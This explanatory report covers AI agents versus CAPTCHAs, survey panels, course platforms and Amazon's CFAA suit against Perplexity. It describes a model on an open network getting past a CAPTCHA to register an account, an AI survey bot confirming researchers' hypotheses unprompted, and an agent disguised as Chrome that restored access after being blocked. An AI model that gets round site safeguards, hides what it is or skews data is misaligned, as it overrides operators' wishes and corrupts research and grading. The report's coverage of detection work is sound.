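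The process check gives the most encouraging results for site owners, but also the least reliable. It can only turn a pass into a failure, so turning it on should never raise a score. Yet GPT-5.4 rose from 36.5% to about 50% on restoring pictures, and Qwen-Max rose from zero to 20% on clicking photographed objects in order. Chance or some difference between the batches of puzzles must explain these increases, so smaller differences in this column probably mean nothing. The fall for Opus 4.6, from 88.0% to 23.8% on the same eight types, is much harder to explain that way.

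Even so, a real site might not see a drop like that, because the researchers wrote the checks themselves and say that HLL does not reproduce the full bot detection of live services. They also don't report how many people would fail, and a check that rejects three-quarters of an agent's attempts is no use to a site if it also rejects a third of its customers.

### Models the benchmark did not test

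HLL does not include Claude Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which are all newer than the models in the table. The limited evidence about them is mixed.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the record of a security exercise in which a misconfiguration had left Mythos 5 connected to the real internet. The model tried to open an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and met a CAPTCHA. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the test stumped the model. An account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) adds that the model couldn't pick out the shape that differed from the others and took so long that the challenge expired. Wang and colleagues had classed a similar odd-one-out test as broken. According to Anthropic, the model eventually registered an account, so the CAPTCHA only delayed it.

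Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game of mock CAPTCHAs by Neal Agarwal. The game isn't easy for people. One commenter on Schneier's post, who had worked in biology for years, was stuck on level 4 because he couldn't work out what counted as a vegetable. Schneier concludes that it is "hard to know what to believe right now".

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different models, and a model that passes nine tests in ten will still get badly stuck on some. One failed attempt by Mythos 5 can't establish a success rate, and a game has no background score that judges how its player behaves. But it would be unwise to assume that newer models do worse than Opus 4.6 did, and a site owner choosing a CAPTCHA today should treat HLL's figures as a minimum for what those models can do.

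For a while, designers may still be able to make tests that separate people from models. Wang and colleagues started with a test in which the solver picks out an animal. The best models passed it more than 95% of the time. After the team rebuilt it to require precise pointing and some counting, the models' success rate fell to zero. But precise pointing is also hard for people with poor sight or unsteady hands, and developers are working to improve it in models because agents need it for ordinary office software.

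### A price for each attempt

A CAPTCHA could never block all automated access, because anyone could pay people to solve it. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes its premise as economic. The site sets a task that is easy for a person but expensive for software, which adds a cost to doing anything at machine speed. Commercial solving services keep that cost down. Wang and colleagues cite prices of 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle.

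Those prices would not have stopped the comment campaigns described earlier. If the FCC had required a CAPTCHA for each of the 18 million fake comments of 2017, solving them all would have cost between $90,000 and $360,000. For the 20,000 emails to the South Coast air district, the cost would have been $100 to $400, in a dispute over rules for an entire industry. A price of a cent or two deters a spammer who expects to earn a fraction of a cent from each message, or someone who wants to try millions of stolen passwords, but not a person who gains several dollars from one fake review or one extra concert ticket.

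AI had not clearly lowered the price of solving a CAPTCHA by late 2025. Wang and colleagues estimated that a successful solve by GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents for the broken types and 10 to 100 times as much for the hard ones. A human worker may well have been cheaper, even for the broken types. The models took tens of seconds, so they were not much faster than people either.

The bigger change is for people who would never have paid a solving service two cents to pass a CAPTCHA. Someone who wanted to file one comment or book one appointment used to fill in the form himself, so the CAPTCHA correctly showed that a person was at the keyboard. Now he can ask an agent to do it, and the agent may pass the CAPTCHA at a cost he won't notice. The remaining cost falls mainly on people who submit in bulk, and for them it works much like a small fee. The site's operators still can't tell whether fifty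 passes came from fifty people.

### How vendors have responded

On April 22, 2026, Google announced Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a successor to reCAPTCHA. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, presents it as a response to AI agents that carry out whole transactions, which Google expects to bring both better service and new kinds of fraud. Google Cloud's *The trust platform for the agentic web* says the product will stop malicious scrapers while "welcoming legitimate AI agents". This aim differs from telling people and software apart. The product tries to recognise agents and judge which ones a site should admit, partly through emerging standards by which agents identify themselves.

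People will notice the new challenge more. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* reports that Google is introducing a QR code to scan with a phone's camera. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a related feature, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification. Writing for the group in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) says the feature will let companies block people who use independent versions of Android. Remote attestation means a device proves to a distant server which software it is running. People often choose these versions of Android to avoid tracking and advertisements.

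Google had already begun to require a recent version of Google Play Services, its own background software, on Android phones that use reCAPTCHA. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, writes that this matters little to most Android owners but is a big problem for those who have removed Google's software. This kind of check doesn't depend on people outperforming software at a task, so progress in AI won't weaken it as it weakened distorted-text tests. But it tests what a visitor owns, so a person without a suitable phone fails it, and someone with an approved phone can presumably scan a code for an agent.

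Google is also testing a challenge that asks for access to the visitor's webcam and analyses video of a hand gesture, such as a wave. Anyone who can't do this gets a visual or audio challenge instead, McNeal reports. This alternative avoids excluding people who have no webcam or can't make the movement, but it means the older puzzles still have to be good enough to keep software out.

A competitor, Friendly Captcha, has used the QR code to advertise its own method. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense* offers proof of work, in which the visitor's browser performs a calculation before the site accepts the form, with "no users locked out". The company has an obvious interest in the comparison, but its method does avoid puzzles, phones and cameras. It keeps the economic idea but doesn't test whether the visitor is human. The calculation takes a little computing time, which one visitor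 won't notice but a sender of millions of messages will. An agent working in a browser faces the same calculation as a person. This suits a site that wants less spam and doesn't mind whether a person or an agent fills in the form, but it wouldn't help a psychologist who needs human answers.

### Whether an agent should try

An agent that can pass a CAPTCHA won't necessarily attempt it, so developers' rules matter as well as models' abilities. OpenAI's rule that an agent must ask its user first preserves part of the test's purpose, because one person can't easily leave a hundred agents filling in forms overnight if each has to stop at every CAPTCHA.

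Letting an agent solve a CAPTCHA for its user disregards the wishes of the site's operator, who may have added the test to keep out all software. The user can let an agent act for her, but she can't give permission on the operator's behalf. A stricter rule would have the agent hand the browser back to her for the few seconds the puzzle takes. Passing the test would then show, as it used to, that a person was present at that moment, but someone who couldn't see the puzzle would be no better off than before.

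The Mythos 5 episode is weak evidence about how Anthropic's products treat CAPTCHAs, because the exercise called for a simulated attack and Anthropic ran the model without the cybersecurity safeguards it builds into released versions. The episode does show that a model pursuing a goal may treat a CAPTCHA as another obstacle to get past unless its developer has trained or instructed it to stop there.

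## Online surveys and coursework: sites that offer agents no API

A survey answer or a quiz score, unlike an argument in a public comment, is useful only if a particular person produced it. A college learns nothing about a student from an agent's score on a chemistry quiz. Survey companies and makers of course software so had little reason to build an API for submitting answers. Respondents and students use ordinary web pages, which computer-use agents can also operate.

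### Paid panels and attention checks

Many researchers find respondents through a paid panel. The panel company signs people up, shows them studies they qualify for, and pays them for each one they finish. The researcher usually sees an ID number and answers, but no name. Phelim Bradley, chief executive of the panel company Prolific, writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026) that Prolific has more than 200,000 participants.

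The pay is small and doesn't depend on how carefully a person reads, so some respondents click through at random. Researchers try to catch them with attention checks, which are questions with an obvious correct answer. *Social validation of post-treatment outcomes of adults who stutter* gives the example of telling respondents to select green when asked for their favourite colour, and then asking for their favourite colour. The researchers excluded 31 of the 1,141 people who began that survey for failing an attention or comprehension check.

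An attention check can misjudge a careful person. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* describes respondents who took the statement "All my friends are aliens" seriously, reasoning that anyone might be an alien to life elsewhere. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out a more basic problem, which is that researchers designed these checks to detect inattention and misunderstanding. A language model reads every word, so it has little trouble passing a test for careless reading.

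### Westwood's test of an AI respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood measured how easily a program could answer online surveys. He built one that used OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete whole surveys. In each run it answered as a different invented person, with an age, education, income and home state. He repeated each main experiment 300 times, and the study covers 139 questions and 43,800 evaluations.

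The program answered 20 attention checks, drawn from published research, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Westwood also gave it tasks meant to expose AI because they are easy for AI but too hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of them, but it named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

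He then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 false respondents, all favouring one candidate, would have changed who was ahead. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other side reverse it. Seventeen dishonest humans could do the same, but an AI response costs about five cents, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

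Leads that small were statistically unreliable anyway, and a careful reader would have called those polls a tie. Averaging several polls, the usual remedy, may not be enough. In Westwood's simulation of ten polls, adding fewer than 30 false answers to each of five was enough to turn a narrow overall lead into an apparent tie. However, these respondents were hypothetical. A real attacker would need accounts with the panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll. Westwood thinks polls that find people by random phone number or address are probably immune.

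He also found that the program often worked out what an experiment was testing and, without being told to, gave answers that supported the hypothesis. This may worry psychologists more, because they would have no reason to suspect data that came out as expected.

### How many AI respondents panels contain

Westwood showed what AI respondents can do but did not measure how common they are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that critics confuse several kinds of AI use. A person may ask a chatbot for help with one answer, or give an agent a link and let it complete a survey. It is much harder to run agents that hold their own panel accounts and take survey after survey without being caught. Rothschild and colleagues say Westwood tested only whether an agent could complete a survey someone had given it. PNAS, which published his study, rejected their reply.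 One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction they draw is sound.

Prolific also paid for one of the two large measurements of 2026. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The team detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and in at most 1% everywhere else. Even the MTurk detections looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots than AI agents, because their answers were poor, while the AI models the team ran for comparison did better than people on nearly all measures.

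Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged all 125 test surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The result is good, but the test was small. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of people could still make no mistakes on 124, so the detection rates at or below 1% might reflect real agents or only false alarms. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine the tool.

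Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on a range of AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. The most effective test was based on how respondents typed. The researchers then gave the survey to 893 respondents on seven platforms.

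| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surveyed in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

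The last column can include people as well as agents because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, people at home can look up answers or paste in text, and either could make them fail a test. This probably explains part of the gap between these figures and Gordon's, which came from a tool meant to detect agents specifically and from participants with high approval ratings. Of the seven platforms, only Prolific, at 6.0%, has a rate that doesn't differ significantly from the in-person rate. Both studies find few agents on Prolific and a serious problem on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

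The same paper weakens Westwood's conclusion that current detection methods are mostly obsolete. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on an extended version of Westwood's instructions, and their tests detected every agent that worked without human help. When a person helped OpenAI's Atlas browser, it avoided detection in a third of runs. The only agent that always avoided detection came from an expert who knew all the tests in advance. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

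That cost, about $6 per response, would make answering surveys unprofitable for anyone doing it for the money. It would hardly matter to someone who wanted to change a poll, because 52 responses would come to about $324. To stop that person, a survey panel has to rely on making it difficult to open 52 accounts.

### People who use AI, and people who cheat without it

Partial help from AI is much more common than full automation. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. In a later pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but even half that number would be a problem for studies of how people express themselves. Asking respondents not to use AI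 had comparatively little effect in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). The study also found that browser agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Westwood's program never did so, because he had told it to answer as a human.

Surveys with a public link are more exposed than panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 survey that researchers expected to draw about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. A jump that large is easy to notice, so 30 false answers among 60 would have done more damage.

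Paid survey fraud is older than these models. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that what looks like a bot is often a person in another country who speaks little English and wants the payment. Bradley also calls inattentive people the more immediate problem. He puts the cost of a respondent who meets a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that pass surveys to many suppliers. The comparison also promotes Prolific, which recruits its own members.

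### What panel companies do about it

Prolific checks participants' identity documents, and in February 2026 it added a tool that looks for non-human behaviour throughout a survey. It refunds researchers twice the cost of a detected agent, but its *Introducing authenticity checks* limits the refund to responses the tool has flagged, so researchers get nothing for agents the tool misses.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that played one consistent person throughout. Those agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining several traces raised the average detection score by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

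Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests often so that nobody can prepare for them. This makes panels harder to audit. Westwood can't examine Prolific's detector, and Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood withholds his code. Both sides have a reason for secrecy, since publishing the detector or the code would help cheaters, but outsiders then have to take much on trust.

Prolific's identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as many respondents, but a participant can still let an agent answer from their own account.

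### Agents in course platforms

A college gives each student an account, and a student who wants an agent to take her quiz lets the agent use her account. Checking her identity would only confirm that the right student had logged in. The college needs to know who did the work, which the student doesn't want to reveal.

Canvas, made by Instructure, is one of the most widely used platforms for coursework. The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat* describes how Yun Moh, a college instructional designer, tested ChatGPT's agent on an assignment in which classmates introduce themselves. The agent introduced itself as Moh. He asked Instructure to block such agents, and nearly a month later its executives replied that they would rather develop new ways of teaching with AI than simply block it. An Instructure spokesman told The Verge that the company "will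 never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and cannot control software on a student's own device.

Blackboard, a rival, gave much the same answer. Its *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) states that an agent using a student's account looks like the student, and that no maker of course software, acting alone, can reliably detect an agent, "much less block one". Blackboard wants AI developers to make their agents sign each request so that colleges can detect them and set their own rules.

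Both companies have a reason not to promise something they might fail to deliver, and Instructure had signed a deal with OpenAI that summer. Their claim fits CJR's finding that websites couldn't distinguish Atlas from ordinary Chrome. But the survey results suggest that the companies' claim is too strong, because the typing test caught every commercial agent that worked unaided. A course platform could measure typing too, at least in essays.

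Detections are harder to act on in coursework than in surveys, because a psychologist can drop a suspicious respondent at a cost of a dollar or two, whereas a college has to accuse someone. If a course platform's tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of honest people, as the five survey tests did, a course of 500 honest students would produce 12 false accusations each time. Universities have had trouble with software that claims to recognise AI-written text, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that they are turning away from it.

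### What AI developers have agreed to

Developers mostly treat cheating as the responsibility of students, or one that students share with schools. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that withholds answers, and its vice president of education told The Verge that helping students use AI well was a "shared responsibility". Google paused a test of a "homework help" button in Chrome after teachers complained. Perplexity advertised its Comet browser to students as a way to complete quizzes. Its spokesperson said that people had used every learning tool "since the abacus" to cheat and that cheaters cheat only themselves, but cheating also affects the employers and nursing schools that rely on grades.

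Teachers found that agents refused academic work only some of the time. In August 2026 The New York Times reported that none of the companies it examined stopped their agents from logging in to course platforms, according to rawveg's blog post *Six Words and a Login*. Educators had asked AI companies to make agents identify themselves on these platforms, but the companies declined. Perplexity argued that identification would endanger students' privacy and security. However, a label reading only "this is an agent" would tell the college that a student was using an agent, which it wants to know, and reveal little else about her.

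Educators have also put pressure on the platforms. The Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature, called in October 2025 for colleges to have the means to block agents. Foothill College, in California, urged its district to join a request that Instructure detect and block them. *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a post on Instructure's forum, complained that the company had marked an earlier request "Will Not Consider".

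### Moving exams and surveys offline

Colleges that couldn't wait for developers or platforms to act changed how they test students. Joseph Brown, who directs the academic integrity programme at Colorado State University, recommends using a locked browser for every assessment in Canvas. The browser restricts what else a student can do on the computer during a test. It should keep out an agent that needs its own browser, but it can't stop a student from using a phone. The University of Missouri System's *The scope of the problem* calls the locked browser "not a complete solution" and says that without supervision, students themselves will decide whether to use AI.

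The clearest evidence for supervised exams comes from Brown University, though it concerns chatbots, not agents. After a shooting on campus in December 2025, the economist Roberto Serrano allowed take-home exams in an advanced course for the first time. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that the midterm average was 96, compared with a range from the 60s to the 80s in earlier years. He held the final in person, and the average fell to 48. *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026), citing Ars Technica, adds that 18 students dropped the course and nine didn't attend the final, and that 22 of those 27 had scored 100 on the midterm.

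Cheating probably doesn't explain the whole 48-point drop. The course drew 86 students instead of the usual 30 or fewer, perhaps because of the take-home exams, and the final may have been harder. The average of 48 was low even compared with earlier supervised midterms, which suggests the class was less prepared. But it is hard to explain why so many students with perfect scores left unless they expected to do much worse in a supervised room.

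Even with a supervised final, the rest of the course stays online. McMaster University's *Agentic AI* warns that students may do well on practice work and still be unready for the exam. Cawley (2026) reported in *'Online exams are now a waste of time'* that a Berkeley professor gave up on homework grades as well as online exams. Blackboard suggests pairing written work with an oral defence, a method it credits to Harvard, but cites no measurements of how well this works. In *These teachers fight AI cheating*, Nitasha Tiku describes a professor who has students play a business simulation and then explain their decisions. If students write their explanations at home, an agent could presumably do that too.

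California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that in-person or handwritten exams would be hardest on working adults, students with disabilities and those who depend on fully online courses. In autumn 2024, 26.5% of American higher-education students took all their courses at a distance, according to federal data cited by rawveg. Leaving exams online could hurt the same people. Anna Mills, an English instructor, argues in 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* that if employers stop trusting online courses, students who work full time and raise families will lose the benefit of their effort.

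Survey researchers can also go offline, by interviewing people in person or drawing a sample from postal addresses. Gordon told Retraction Watch that abandoning online samples for in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", because in-person samples are usually less diverse. He works for a company that sells online samples, but the switch would be difficult in practice. A psychologist can't require a thousand strangers who are paid a dollar each to show up in person, the way a college can require its students to come to an exam room.

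## Amazon against Perplexity and Meta: blocking shopping agents

Colleges could only ask AI developers to make their agents identify themselves. Amazon demanded the same of Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, and sued when Perplexity refused. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this was the first case in which a US federal appeals court considered how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. That court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against Amazon in August 2026. The next month, Amazon used technical means to block Meta's agent, Muse.

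### From a warning to an injunction

Comet works much like Google Chrome but has an optional agent, which the courts call the Assistant. A customer can ask it to find a product on Amazon and buy it from her account. Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes in the appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, that Amazon warned Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release in 2025 that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Amazon repeated the warning after the Assistant began shopping there.

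Amazon's terms required agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string showing that a customer had switched on the Assistant. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleged that Perplexity labelled the agent's activity as Chrome, so that it "covertly poses as a human customer". An accurate label would have let Amazon block the Assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to send one.

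Amazon blocked the Assistant in August 2025, but Perplexity restored access with an update within 24 hours, according to the software vendor Commit's description of Amazon's court filings.

Amazon then sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Perplexity called bullying, and sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, described a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

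On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She had called the question close, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* reports that Perplexity asked her to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market valuation. She refused because the order affected only one use of one product.

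The injunction barely took effect, if at all. Chesney delayed it for seven days to let Perplexity appeal, and by March 17 the Ninth Circuit had suspended it, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported, so the Assistant could keep shopping during the appeal.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to stop people from breaking into computers that belonged to the government or held financial or national security information. The Act now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes Amazon's servers. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company that has suffered losses can sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information as a result, and thereby caused at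 least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Amazon could show its loss most easily, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. It was harder to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers and whether a customer's permission was enough to authorize that access.

Amazon's best precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it had messages sent within Facebook to its users' friends, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held Power liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the holding as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their login details. On that reading, a customer's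 permission could not override Amazon's warnings.

Perplexity relied on Van Buren v. United States, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. The Court also held that someone who is entitled to see information doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A bank clerk who looks up a neighbour's balance out of curiosity may lose her job, but she hasn't broken this law if her login covers that account.

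IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by a privacy professionals' association, applies the second holding to Amazon's demand for identification. A customer may enter her own account, so a rule that her agent must identify itself is a condition of her contract with Amazon. Breaking it may be a breach of contract, but it isn't hacking. The argument is persuasive about the agent's failure to identify itself but weaker against Amazon's direct warnings to Perplexity, which resemble Facebook's letter to Power.

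A third case, hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, gave Perplexity limited help. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data does not count as access without authorisation, but Comet went into password-protected accounts. The court's description of the Act's purpose as preventing intrusion, "specifically, computer hacking", was more useful to Perplexity. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes, hiQ itself eventually lost. A lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

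### Why the court said the customer enters the store

The Ninth Circuit's decision of August 4, 2026, depended on how Comet works. Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find a new filter for her vacuum cleaner. Her browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which search result to open. Her browser then requests the next page, so only the browser, and not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

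Smith quoted much of this description from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. He concluded that Perplexity did not directly contact Amazon's servers.

The court then considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't gain access in the legal sense, but Perplexity could still have used it to enter. Smith answered that the customer was using the Assistant, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

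This is the least developed part of the opinion. The customer chose the goal, but Perplexity's servers determined how to reach it, and calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whether the customer or Perplexity was using it. At the hearing in June, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't act on its own, and it doesn't choose which product to buy.

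The court admitted that no earlier case fitted well. In Power Ventures, it had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorisation. In Meta v. BrandTotal, a lower-court case, a browser extension had recorded data that Facebook had already sent to its users. The judge found no violation, but the extension only collected data passively, whereas the Assistant moves around the store.

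The ruling depends heavily on where the browser runs. If an AI company ran the browser on its own servers and logged in to the same customer's account, its machines would contact Amazon directly. The case would then look more like Power Ventures, even though the customer would get the same filter and Amazon the same order. Ropes & Gray, Wilson Sonsini and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* all tell AI developers that a direct connection carries more legal risk. The distinction follows from the word "access" but has little to do with whether an agent harms a shop or its customers.

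Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA's words mean the same in civil and criminal cases, so a victory for Amazon could have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. He doubted that Congress had meant to make it a crime to shop with an AI browser.

However, if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, she may be liable herself. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against users. *Van Buren* probably protects a customer who has a valid account and has broken only a term of use, but the court did not decide the point.

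The claim under California's law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the court read it as still concerned with the person who causes the input.

### Harm and the public interest

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must also show that it is likely to suffer harm that money can't later repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public. Chesney had found for Amazon on all of these, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

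Amazon's evidence of harm to customers consisted of declarations that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". Smith considered this weak. In an earlier case, the court had recognised harm to a company whose new customers would not receive goods it had promised them. Here the alleged harm was a slightly worse shopping experience, and customers who had chosen to use the Assistant might well blame it rather than Amazon.

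The security evidence was also weak. In a declaration, Amazon's expert described only one risk involving a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that the company had dealt with them. The court accepted that the Assistant might pose some risk to Amazon, but didn't think the evidence justified an injunction.

The court's reasoning on the remaining factors follows largely from its view of the law. It found that Perplexity was probably doing nothing illegal, so an injunction would burden the company needlessly and the public would gain nothing. Smith added that an order would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. Both claims are plausible, but the opinion cites no evidence that shoppers get better or cheaper goods with an agent. The court didn't need to show that shopping agents are good for consumers,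 because it was deciding whether Amazon was entitled to an unusual remedy.

### What Amazon can still claim

The decision addresses only Amazon's chances of winning, based on the meaning of access and the evidence filed so far. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's costs counted as a loss under the Act. It also left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access.

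Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The August ruling sends the case back to the district court.

A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind its customers. IAPP points out that the provisions on agents address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not companies like Perplexity that build agents. Amazon could sue a customer for shopping through an agent, but it seems to have little reason to.

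Amazon could try other claims against Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here Amazon's servers), tortious interference (wrongly disrupting Amazon's contracts with its customers), and the part of US copyright law that forbids circumventing technical protections. The court expressed no view on any of them. A trespass claim might be difficult, because an agent shopping for one customer puts little load on the servers.

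Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, a company whose software let ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves with continuing help from RMG, but RMG was still liable on several grounds. He suggests that courts may examine exactly how much each AI company does for its users, which would produce inconsistent rulings and large legal bills.

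### Security, advertising and the customer's authority

Amazon's best argument is that it should know what is using its customers' accounts. A logged-in agent can see a customer's past orders and delivery addresses and spend her money using a stored card. Chesney found strong evidence that private account information went to Perplexity's servers. Amazon can't check how well another company protects that information, but a customer whose agent leaks her address or orders the wrong thing may well complain to Amazon first. The weak evidence about Comet does not show that agents in general are safe.

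Amazon also compares agents to delivery and travel services, which tell a business whom they represent, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. This standard is reasonable, and a customer loses little if her agent meets it. But those services identify themselves to businesses that mostly want their orders, whereas Amazon intended to turn Perplexity away.

Amazon may also be blocking agents to protect its advertising revenue, which FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon* puts at $68.6 billion in 2025. Sellers pay for prominent places in the search results because people look at them, but an agent told to find the cheapest filter that fits has no reason to spend time on them. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard"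 users with ads. According to FindLaw, Amazon disputes this and says it is worried about a degraded shopping experience.

Both motives could be real. Amazon could support its explanation by comparing what customers pay and how often they return goods with and without the Assistant. That would be much better evidence than a declaration that the Assistant "may not" find the best price.

The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon's injunction. Its members have a similar interest in controlling AI browsers such as Atlas.

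Perplexity mainly argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. The customer is allowed to log in to her account and buy a filter, and she has chosen to do so with Perplexity's help. Her son would not be hacking if he ran the same errand for her. EFF welcomed the ruling on similar grounds, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. On this view, Amazon objecting to the Assistant is like a shop objecting to a customer's choice of browser.

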